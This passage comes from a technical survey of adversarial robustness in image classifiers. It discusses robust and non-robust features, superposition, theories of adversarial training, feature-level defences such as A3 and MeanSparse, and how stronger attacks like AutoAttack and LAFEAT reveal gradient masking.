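1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network) with seven steps of PGD. The limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, which may be at most 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
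3. Alter the starting image z by 1,000 steps of gradient descent on ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂, where g(x) is the robust network's representation of x. The pixels may change by any amount.
4. Give the resulting image the label y.
5. Train a new network on these images without an attack, and test it on the original test images.

The random starting point matters because its own features have no connection with the label y. Any feature that the robust network ignores should therefore be useless in the rebuilt data. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. They also tried starting from random noise. The robust accuracies below are under PGD:

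| Training images | Training | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, starting from images | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, starting from noise | Ordinary | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Rebuilt from a standard network, starting from images | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

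Ordinary training on the original images gave no robustness at radius 0.5, but ordinary training on images rebuilt from the robust network gave 22% to 29%, about a third of what adversarial training achieved.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of dataset, in which only non-robust features should help:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
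2. For each image, choose a target class t, either at random or as the next class in a fixed order.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD, within a Euclidean radius of 0.5, to make the standard network assign the image to t.
4. Label the image t, and train a new network on the results.

To a person, nearly all the labels look wrong. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog but may carry the label "frog". Networks trained on these pictures nevertheless did well on the original test images with their correct labels:

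| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups many of ImageNet's animal classes into nine, and the radius there was 3.)

Assigning target classes in a fixed order gives lower accuracy than assigning them at random, but stronger evidence. With random targets, the attack may add a little visible evidence for the target class, and Goh found in a published response that this leakage can account for a small part of the accuracy. With a fixed order, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly, so a network that learned only that content would assign every test image to the next class and score about zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned the patterns that the attack added, and those patterns must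 also occur in ordinary photographs.

Shared non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples computed on one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with a fixed order of target classes. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

### What AutoAttack leaves of the rebuilt-image result

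The rebuilt images support the feature explanation only if the new network is robust. Ilyas and colleagues attacked it with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with the C&W loss, and its accuracy at radius 0.25 levelled off at about 48%. But these attacks all follow the network's gradients, so gradient masking could make them all fail.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found masking of this kind. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 from a network trained against changes to each pixel, trained four networks on the result, and tested them at 8/255:

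| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% |

They saw the same failure with their own dataset, which they made by adjusting training images directly until a simple model fitted to them resisted PGD. The small convolutional network trained on that dataset scored 67.03% under PGD, compared with 31.49% when it was adversarially trained. But under AutoAttack it scored 0.00%, compared with 26.18% for adversarial training. On both datasets, the networks became extremely confident about almost every image. For correctly classified images, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow.

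This seemed to refute the original result, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, noticed that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and shifting the training images. They varied the augmentation on images rebuilt from a network trained with a Euclidean limit, and tested with AutoAttack:

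| Augmentation | Clean | Euclidean radius 0.5 | 4/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Shifted crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and color changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

With flips and crops, robust accuracy is 19.49% at the radius where Ilyas and colleagues reported 21.85% under PGD. The training settings differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the original effect seems to be real under its own threat model. Li and colleagues conclude, more harshly, that the rebuilt dataset gives a false sense of robustness. Their evidence is better under other conditions. When they trained encoders on rebuilt images with three methods that don't use labels, then added only a linear classifier, robust accuracy at 4/255 fell as low as 0.23%.

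Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the test perturbation. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, about three and a half times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed. Perturbation size can't be the whole reason, because Tsilivis and colleagues report similar failures with the original public dataset under Euclidean attacks. Augmentation also matters, since it more than doubled robust accuracy while adding only four points of clean accuracy. The rebuilt images therefore don't determine the robustness by themselves.

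### How far the inference goes

The rebuilding procedure doesn't create robustness on its own. When Ilyas and colleagues applied it to a standard network, the images it produced gave no robustness at radius 0.5. The rebuilt images also don't simply encode the robust network's weights, because the results were the same when the new network had a different architecture.

It is less certain that the images contain only robust features. Gradient descent controls the features the robust network uses, and Ilyas and colleagues assume it leaves all other features unchanged. Nobody can check this without a list of those other features. The new network's robustness was also far below the robust network's 70.90%. Ilyas and colleagues found that some of this shortfall already appears on new rebuilt images, and that testing on ordinary images increases it. The new network may also have learned non-robust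 patterns that remained after the rebuilding.

The larger problem is that the rebuilt images came from an adversarially trained network. The second training run used no attack, but the first one did, and it affected the second through the images. The experiment therefore shows that features can carry robustness from one network to another, but not that anything other than a training attack can produce those features.

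Ilyas and colleagues compare the experiment to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Even direct imitation of a robust teacher doesn't guarantee a robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains theoretically how a highly robust teacher's supervision can harm the way a student learns features and so fail to improve the student's robustness.

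### Rival accounts: shortcuts, bugs and interference

Li and colleagues also question whether non-robust features deserve to be called features of the data. If they were real, they argue, other ways of learning should benefit from them too. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that need no labels:

- contrastive learning, which gives similar representations to altered copies of the same image
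- masked image modeling, which fills in hidden patches
- diffusion models, which remove noise

For each method and each kind of feature, the ratio is the accuracy from images with only that kind of feature divided by the accuracy from natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134, respectively.

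"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for one way of learning. But these features came from networks trained on labels. When the features came from a contrastive network instead, contrastive learning reached 60.02% accuracy from them, while training on labels reached only 18.71%. So each method seems to have its own non-robust features. This undermines the idea that such features are equally available to every learner, but not the claim that matters for adversarial training, which is that a classifier trained on labels relies on features an attacker can reverse.

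Some adversarial examples may not involve features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. Removing every non-robust feature from the data would not prevent them.

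#### Features that share directions

Another account attributes a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples to how it stores features. A layer with 500 activations has only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent more than 500 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and this effect is called interference. Few features are active at once on natural images, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features together so that their interference adds up.

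In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a task in which they could compute the right answer after any change to the input. Each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network must pass this evidence through a narrow layer, for instance evidence for six classes through two activations.

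If wᵢ is the direction for class i in that layer, the best attack from class j to class k changes the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ). If the directions have equal length and are at right angles, this is zero for every class except j and k. The attacker could then change only the evidence for those two classes, and could change an accurate network's answer only by changing the right answer too. If the directions overlap, small changes to the evidence for unrelated classes also affect the network's answer, so an attack can make the network wrong without changing the right answer.

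PGD found almost exactly these perturbations, with an average cosine between 0.92 and 0.97. Some agreement is expected, because the formula is the gradient of the margin in a linear network, and PGD follows gradients. The transfer results are more informative. The success rate of attacks computed on one network and used on another rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in the two networks became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in vision transformers (a type of image network) with a narrow layer before the classifier. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

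Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. Networks can use negative biases to cancel small activations caused by interference, but an attacker can push the total interference past the level these biases can suppress. Interference can also build up across layers, since false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the evidence of Stevinson and colleagues from deep networks consists of correlations with interference in the final layer. They have not applied their formula to features recovered from earlier layers.

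The effects of adversarial training don't easily distinguish the interference account from the non-robust features account, because both predict that the network will use fewer features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two accounts. It finds that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features, which leaves less superposition, and suggests that these features are harmful both because an attacker can flip them and because they interfere more with others. The wrongly labelled images are harder to explain by interference alone. If the perturbations exploited only the way one network stores its features, a new network should learn little from them about real photographs, unless its own features overlapped in much the same way.

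### A theory for linear classifiers

These experiments show that robust and standard networks differ, but not how the training attack produces the difference. Ilyas and colleagues explain how it does so in a simple case, where the two classes are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best ordinary classifier weights the input by Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates vary independently, each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance, so a coordinate with a small mean can have a large weight if it varies very little.

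Adversarial training learns the same means but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the radius grows. Take one coordinate with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, but ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10. If λ is 10, the new variances are about 1.19 and 0.137, so the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The attacker can easily shift the second coordinate past its mean, and adversarial training has removed most of its influence. Both coordinates were there from the start, however, and only their weights changed. A deep network can also change the features themselves.

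### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyze a network with one hidden layer that learns its features. They assume that each image has the form

x = Mz + ξ

where the columns of M are d patterns at right angles to each other, z lists how much of each pattern the image contains, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, with k a little below the square root of d at most. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, in which every pattern counts about equally.

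With clean training on this data, the network learns useful features and classifies new images almost perfectly. But each gradient step also adds to the weights a little of the direction that correlates with the label on average. Every pattern correlates slightly with the label, so this direction is a sum of all d patterns. Over many steps, a small amount of this sum builds up in each neuron's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li call this accumulated part a dense mixture.

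A numerical example shows how a mixture of many patterns makes a network vulnerable. Suppose there are a million patterns and an image contains 100 of them, each with strength 0.1, so that the image has length 1. A mixture of all the patterns, also with length 1, contains 0.001 of each. The image's overlap with the mixture is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.0001 with mostly random signs, so it is typically about 0.001. An attacker who adds a perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture changes the overlap by 0.1, a hundred times as much. Yet the perturbation changes each pattern by only 0.0001, a thousandth of the strength of a pattern in the image. The mixture hardly affects the network's output on clean images, so clean training does little to remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that clean training leaves the network with almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and a penalty on large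 weights.

Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves the rest of each neuron mostly unchanged, which is what the paper's title means by purification. This doesn't need a strong attack. All the neurons carry parts of the same mixture, and these parts add up in the gradient with respect to the input, so a single gradient step should point largely along the mixture. Training on the resulting images then penalizes the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that training with this one-step attack makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size, so a stronger training attack could add almost nothing in this setting.

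The network needs its nonlinearity to be robust. Once the mixture is gone, a perturbation spread over many patterns gives each neuron only a weak signal, which a ReLU neuron can filter out because it outputs zero below a threshold. Linear classifiers can't do this, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that none is meaningfully robust on this data, even where a linear classifier separates the clean classes. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks could learn the clean task but not the robust one.

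Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for purification in AlexNet and in a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the cosine between each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training. It was high for most neurons (they suggest 0.8 as a typical threshold), compared with less than about 0.2 between different neurons or between a neuron and its random initialization. Adversarial training took the ResNet from over 80% clean accuracy and no robustness to over 65% clean and over 42% robust accuracy. However, they started adversarial training from the cleanly trained weights, which favors small changes. The high cosines show that small changes can be enough to improve robustness, but a network trained adversarially from scratch may learn quite different features.

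### Competition between robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) presents a theory in which robust and non-robust features compete directly. An image consists of many patches, each containing noise and one of two feature vectors for the image's class, either the robust u with strength α or the non-robust v with strength β. Robust features, such as a cat's ears, are strong but appear in few patches, while non-robust features, such as faint textures, are weak but appear in many. The attacker can make changes about as large as β but much smaller than α.

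The network has one layer of convolutional filters, with an activation that grows like the cube of its input near zero. Early in training, a filter w with positive overlap with both features therefore learns them at rates proportional to

(w·u)² Σα³ for the robust feature, and (w·v)² Σβ³ for the non-robust one

where each sum runs over the patches that contain the feature. Li and Li assume that the second sum is much larger. Suppose an image has one robust patch with α = 1 and 10,000 non-robust patches with β = 0.1. The sums are 1 and 10, so the non-robust feature grows ten times as fast from the same starting point. The squared factors then widen its lead. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, the gradients become small and the robust feature remains mostly unlearned.

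Suppose the training attack lowers every strength by 0.08. The robust sum falls only from 1 to 0.78, but the non-robust sum falls from 10 to 0.08, so the robust feature grows about ten times as fast as the non-robust one. Li and Li prove, again with a one-step attack, that adversarial training suppresses the learning of non-robust features and strengthens that of robust ones. They report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN agree. But most versions of the feature explanation would lead to the same results, so the experiments only weakly support the particular model of patches.

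The attack can also suppress useful features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) studies features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In its simplified model, adversarial training keeps these cross-class features when the attack radius is below a threshold and gives them zero weight above it, while features specific to one class always keep a positive weight. A larger radius can therefore change which features the network uses, so training doesn't simply keep robust features and discard non-robust ones.

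### Where the assumptions fail

Both theories of network training predict more success than networks achieve on photographs. For the data the theories assume, training against a one-step attack is enough for lasting robustness, but on photographs this training can collapse, and even the best networks are far from fully robust. In the theory of Allen-Zhu and Li, a network can also be nearly perfect on both clean and attacked images, but their own ResNet lost clean accuracy when it became robust.

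Several assumptions could be responsible. Real networks have many layers, and their loss surfaces can curve sharply enough to make a one-step attack useless. Both theories also place features at right angles to each other, while real features overlap. Li and Li's balance between strong and common features is hard to achieve too. If a robust feature is ten times as strong as a non-robust one, the non-robust feature has to appear in well over 1,000 patches for every robust patch, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixel positions. If the robust feature is only three times as strong, 27 patches are enough to balance the sums. That is more plausible for such small images, but the proofs assume a larger gap in strength.

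The theories also disagree about what adversarial training changes. Allen-Zhu and Li state that it cleans a small part of each feature, without learning new robust features or removing existing non-robust ones. Li and Li describe a shift from one set of features to another. Both could be right, since Allen-Zhu and Li measured networks that had already finished clean training, while Li and Li follow the competition between features from a random start. Tracking the features of the same deep network from both starting points would be a good way to test this.

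### What robust representations are like

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared the representations of standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet and ImageNet. They altered one image's pixels until its representation matched that of a second image, the same operation that produced the rebuilt dataset.

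With a standard network, the altered image usually still looked like the first image, even though the network represented it almost exactly like the second. With a robust network, the altered image came to resemble the second, even for images from classes the network had never seen. When Engstrom and colleagues required the altered image to stay close to the first, they could still match the second image's representation in a standard network but not in a robust one. The required change was much larger than the radius used in training, so the training had affected more than the immediate neighborhood of each image.

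They also altered images to increase a single activation in the representation. In robust networks, this made recognizable shapes and patterns appear, and increasing the same activation produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images. In standard networks, the alterations usually produced meaningless texture.

This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training changes the representation as well as the decision layer on top of it. But a representation that people can recognize isn't necessarily robust, and the comparison can't show how much of the robust accuracy comes from these properties.

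### Attacks transfer between robust networks

If adversarial training leads different networks to the same robust features, attacks on those features should transfer well between robust networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures with free adversarial training, a faster method that updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation. They then computed adversarial examples on four smaller architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet images and a radius of 16/255. The table gives the average accuracy of the target networks, where a lower figure means a more successful attack:

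| Attack computed on | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained networks usually have lower clean accuracy, so the fair comparison is between attacks on the same kind of target. Attacks from robust networks lowered accuracy by six points more than attacks from standard networks when the target was standard, and by 35 points more when the target was robust. This advantage appeared for both convolutional networks and transformers, including when attacks made with one type were used against the other.

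Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage to similar robust features in the different networks. The large gap for robust targets supports this explanation, since attacks on features that robust networks no longer use should do little harm to them. Smoother gradients may also contribute, because they could make a perturbation less specific to the network that produced it. That would also explain the smaller gain against standard targets. The comparison used only one attack, which was designed to transfer well, at twice the usual radius of 8/255, so the size of the effect may differ in the standard setting.

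A robust network can therefore look safe when evaluators test it only with attacks transferred from standard networks, but fail badly against attacks transferred from another robust network.

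## Training methods that act on a network's internal features

Adversarial training changes a network's representation. If robustness comes from that representation, training it directly should also make the network robust, perhaps without a strong training attack. Researchers have tried many such methods, and most have either added a few points of robust accuracy to adversarial training or failed when tested with a better attack.

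### Freezing the features of a robust network

The most direct evidence on where a network's robustness lies comes from Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*. They divided the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues into 17 blocks, reset the last block to random weights and retrained only that block on clean images. Then they did the same with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on.

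Retraining only the final blocks didn't lower accuracy under PGD-20, and retraining just the decision layer and the normalization block before it even raised accuracy slightly. But robustness dropped suddenly as more blocks were retrained. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 behaved the same way.

So the decision layer doesn't need adversarial training if the representation beneath it is robust. A short inequality shows why. Let h(x) be the representation, and let w be the decision layer's weights for the right class minus its weights for a rival class. The attacker can change the margin between the two classes by at most

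|w·h(x + δ) − w·h(x)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂

If no allowed change to the input moves the representation far, a decision layer with moderate weights is hard to attack, however it was trained, as long as its margin is larger than the most an attack can change its scores. The size of the margin depends on how well the representation separates the classes.

The separation matters when the features are reused for a new task. Shafahi and colleagues froze the robust CIFAR-100 network and trained only a new decision layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The resulting network had 72.05% accuracy on clean images and 17.70% under PGD-20. With a source network trained in the standard way, the same procedure gave 83.05% and 0.00%. Some robustness therefore transfers without adversarial training on the new task, but far less than the 45.84% reached by the network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

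Part of the loss occurs because the features were trained to separate other classes. Another experiment used a network adversarially trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes. A new decision layer for the same classes reached 25.16% accuracy under PGD-20, and one for the other half reached 15.86%.

Retraining the whole network on clean images destroys the robustness. To prevent this, they added a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the distance between the new representation of each clean image and the robust network's original one. These are the results for CIFAR-100 features moved to CIFAR-10:

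| Penalty weight λ | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Features frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With almost no penalty, the network loses nearly all its robustness. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.005, it is as robust as the frozen network and its clean accuracy is seven points higher. The penalty uses no attacked images, but the network starts from robust weights, so the experiment shows how to preserve robust features. It doesn't show that a standard network would become robust by imitating those features on clean images.

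In the table, clean accuracy is eleven points lower with frozen robust features than with frozen standard ones. But the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that robust networks are better starting points for clean accuracy than standard ones when the whole network is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning helps explain the difference because it lets the features adapt to the new task, though fine-tuning on clean images can also erase the robustness.

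Shafahi and colleagues tested only with 20-step attacks, so their robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high. They did catch one case of gradient masking. When they stacked five hidden layers on frozen features from a standard ImageNet network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.00% to 6.61% under PGD but was still 0.00% under the margin-based C&W attack. Networks built on robust features kept their accuracy under C&W as layers were added, so the contrast between the two kinds of features doesn't depend on the masking.

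This is good evidence that robustness lies mainly in the representation. But it provides little information about what else could have produced that representation, because every robust source network came from adversarial training.

### Pairing clean and attacked outputs

The inequality suggests training a network so that attacks move its internal values less. Logit pairing does this at the logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which adds a term to the loss of adversarial training:

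λ · ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖²

Here z(x) is the list of logits, and δ comes from the training attack. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-evaluated the defence with a longer PGD attack and found 0.6% accuracy under the threat model it was designed for.

Pairing can make a strong training attack more useful, but it can't replace one. The pairing term is small whenever the training attack fails to move the logits, so it offers no protection against gradient masking. This fits Xie and Yuille's results, described above, in which pairing added a few points when the training attack took twenty or thirty steps and almost nothing when it took five or ten.

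TRADES uses a similar idea and has held up much better. Its attack maximizes the same difference in outputs that its penalty reduces. Logit pairing's attack maximizes the classification loss instead, so it may miss the changes that move the logits most. This may not be the main reason logit pairing failed, though, because it also trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, which Xie and Yuille found very harmful on ImageNet when the training attack was weak.

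### Shaping the distances between features

Metric learning trains a network to represent images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this to attacked images during adversarial training, pulling each one's representation towards its own class and away from others.

*LAFEAT*, by Yu, Gao and Xu, describes feature scattering as training with an attack that tries to move an image's features as far as possible from their clean values. Hypersphere embedding rescales the features and the decision layer's weights to a fixed length, so that only the angles between them matter. Another method restricts the hidden space by giving each class its own well-separated region.

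Clustering training (ClusTR) comes closest to a pure test of the prediction because it uses no training attack. It trains the network to group images into clusters by class, then classifies a new image by its distance to the clusters. The ClusTR paper reports better results under PGD than adversarial training achieves.

RobustBench lists these results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
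|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14% | 53.74% |
| Metric learning | 86.21% | 47.41% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 36.64% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Clustering training | 91.03% | 0.00% |

The linear example from the beginning shows how clustering can fail so completely. With every weight equal to 1, the classifier's sum is 11 for every input of class +1 and −11 for every input of class −1. The clusters have no spread and are 22 apart, but an attacker can move the sum by 20.2, far past the boundary at zero.

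Clustering controls where clean images lie in feature space, but robustness depends on the furthest an allowed perturbation can move them. Finding that largest movement is an inner maximization, as in adversarial training. A method that skips this step must limit the movement another way, such as with a provable bound, or rely on it happening to be small.

Metric learning scores 3.4 points higher than the network of Mądry and colleagues with the same architecture, a modest advantage over a weak baseline. RobustBench lists a plain adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 49.25%, and TRADES at 53.08% with the architecture that metric learning used. Hypersphere embedding has the highest score in the table, but it used a wider network. Ordinary adversarial training that stops before robust overfitting scores 53.42% with the same network, 0.3 points less.

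Contrastive pre-training teaches a network to represent altered copies of an image similarly before it sees any labels. In the robust version, one of the alterations is an adversarial perturbation, a training attack that pushes the copies' representations apart instead of targeting the label. A decision layer, or the whole network, then learns from labelled images.

Contrastive learning without a training attack doesn't seem to produce lasting robustness even from favorable data, judging by the label-free encoders that Li and colleagues trained on images rebuilt from a robust network. The closest entry on RobustBench uses label-free, non-contrastive pre-training followed by adversarial fine-tuning. Its robust accuracy is 51.56%, 2.3 points higher than the plain ResNet-50's, but it combines three networks, which alone could account for the gain.

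### Modules added to a network

Researchers can also add a component that cleans up the features as they pass through the network, rather than change the loss. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that adversarial perturbations make a network's feature maps visibly noisy. Its denoising block replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to similar ones. It then passes the result through a small convolution and adds it back to the original features. A network with these blocks still needs adversarial training, and with it had 42.6% accuracy on ImageNet under a 2,000-step attack. Xie and Yuille's 152-layer network without such blocks had 39.2% in what seems to be the same test.

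Later modules work on channels, the separate feature maps within a layer. CAS and CIFS estimate which channels carry non-robust features for a given image and suppress those channels. FSR separates robust from non-robust features and tries to recover useful information from the non-robust ones.

The newest of these modules is activation amplification and attenuation, or A3, which Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, introduced. It usually sits after the network's last block and works as follows:

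1. Average each channel over the image, and use a small learned matrix to turn these averages into a mask m with a value near 0 or 1 for each channel.
2. Add up the absolute activations in all channels to get s₁, and in the masked channels only to get s₂.
3. Compute f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁), which lies between 0 and 1.
4. Set the scale to f for masked channels and 1 − f for the others.
5. Multiply each channel by 1 minus its scale to attenuate it, or by 1 plus its scale to amplify it.

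If the activations add up to 1,000 and the masked channels contribute 100, f is about 0.67. Attenuation multiplies the masked channels by 0.33 and the others by 0.67, so the masked channels lose half their relative influence. Amplification multiplies the masked channels by 1.67 and the others by 1.33, which increases the masked channels' relative influence.

The network uses amplification only during training, as a negative example, and uses only attenuation at test time. One additional loss penalizes the network if its error on attacked images is higher with attenuation than with amplification. Another pulls the attenuated logits for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified logits.

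Gonçalves and colleagues compared the modules on an 18-layer ResNet with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They also tested the A3 network with its module switched off:

| Network | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 49.12% | 44.28% | 4.84 |
| CAS | 50.02% | 43.40% | 6.62 |
| CIFS | 51.30% | 43.65% | 7.65 |
| FSR | 51.45% | 45.92% | 5.53 |
| A3, switched off | 51.56% | 46.72% | 4.84 |
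| A3, switched on | 58.66% | 47.28% | 11.38 |

CAS and CIFS improve accuracy under PGD but lower it under AutoAttack. A3 improves accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack. With the A3 module switched off at test time, the trained network still gains 2.4 points under both attacks. Switching the module on adds another 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the module's effect at test time therefore seems to be gradient masking, while the gain that holds under both attacks comes from how the module's losses changed the other layers during training.

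Gonçalves and colleagues argue that A3 doesn't mask gradients. They show that accuracy falls with more attack steps and a larger perturbation radius, and that the black-box Square Attack is weaker than the white-box attacks. These checks can't rule out partial masking, and the paper reports no attack adapted to the module. An obvious adaptive attack would compute the perturbation with the module switched off, when the gradients appear normal, and apply it with the module on. This attack could easily remove the last 0.6 points.

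The baselines in the A3 experiments are also weak. With a WideResNet-34-10, TRADES reached 49.33% robust accuracy alone and 51.41% with A3. RobustBench lists ordinary TRADES with the same architecture at 53.08%, although at a slightly smaller perturbation radius. The comparison within the A3 experiments is still informative, but nobody has shown that A3 improves a well-trained network.

### MeanSparse

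MeanSparse avoids the problem of weak starting points, because it modifies the best network available. It needs no further training. After adversarial training is finished, it adds an operator to the network's activations that removes small variations around each channel's mean:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and output = a otherwise

Here a is an activation, μ is the channel's mean over the training data, and T is a threshold proportional to the channel's usual spread. If μ is 0.5 and T is 0.05, the operator sets every activation between 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.5. An attack that moves an activation from 0.51 to 0.54 then has no effect on later layers. The idea is that small variations contribute little to the right answer, but an attacker can combine many of them.

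On the top-ranked RobustBench network, the operator lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.60%. It seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adapted attack reduced that figure to 73.10%.

The operator masks gradients in much the same way as rounding in the linear example, because its output is constant between 0.45 and 0.55 and its gradient there is zero. The adapted attack used BPDA to get around this. Under this attack, the modified network classified 61 fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly than the original.

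Removing noise may have made the network less robust because the output jumps at the edge of the flat range. Moving the activation from 0.549 to 0.551 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.551, a change about 25 times as large. The operator may also erase small variations that helped the network resist attacks. The loss of robustness is probably not due to chance, because the fourth-ranked network lost 2.1 points in the same way.

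AutoAttack's automatic warning didn't flag either case, and RobustBench doesn't mark the MeanSparse results as potentially unreliable. The warning depends on Square Attack finding errors that the gradient attacks missed, but Square Attack is usually much weaker than those attacks on a robust network. The warning can expose a defence that relies mostly on masking, but probably not one where masking adds two points to a robust accuracy of 73%.

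### Attacking the hidden layers

If a defence makes the features look robust without changing them much, an attacker can aim at the features directly. LAFEAT, the attack of Yu and colleagues, does this within the usual limit on the pixels:

1. Freeze the defended network, and train a small classifier on the output of each hidden block.
2. Choose the hidden block that is easiest to attack. This is usually the last but one.
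3. Run a version of PGD that maximizes the loss on a weighted mixture of the hidden classifier's logits and the network's own logits, and try several weights.
4. Count the attack as a success only if the original network gives a wrong answer.

The attack also scales the logits so that the gradient doesn't vanish, and it shrinks its steps over time. Its strongest form targets each wrong class in turn. Adding the hidden classifier helped most across combinations of these techniques.

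Yu and colleagues tested twenty defences on CIFAR-10. The following five include stylized adversarial defence, which uses a neural network to generate its training examples:

| Defence | Accuracy claimed | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 62.14% | 53.74% | 53.64% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
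| Restricted hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% | 0.03% |

LAFEAT finds more errors than AutoAttack on every defence, though its strongest form may use about twelve times as many passes through the network per image. The size of the improvement matters more than the ranking. It is about a tenth of a point for TRADES and hypersphere embedding, and 2.3 points for stylized adversarial defence.

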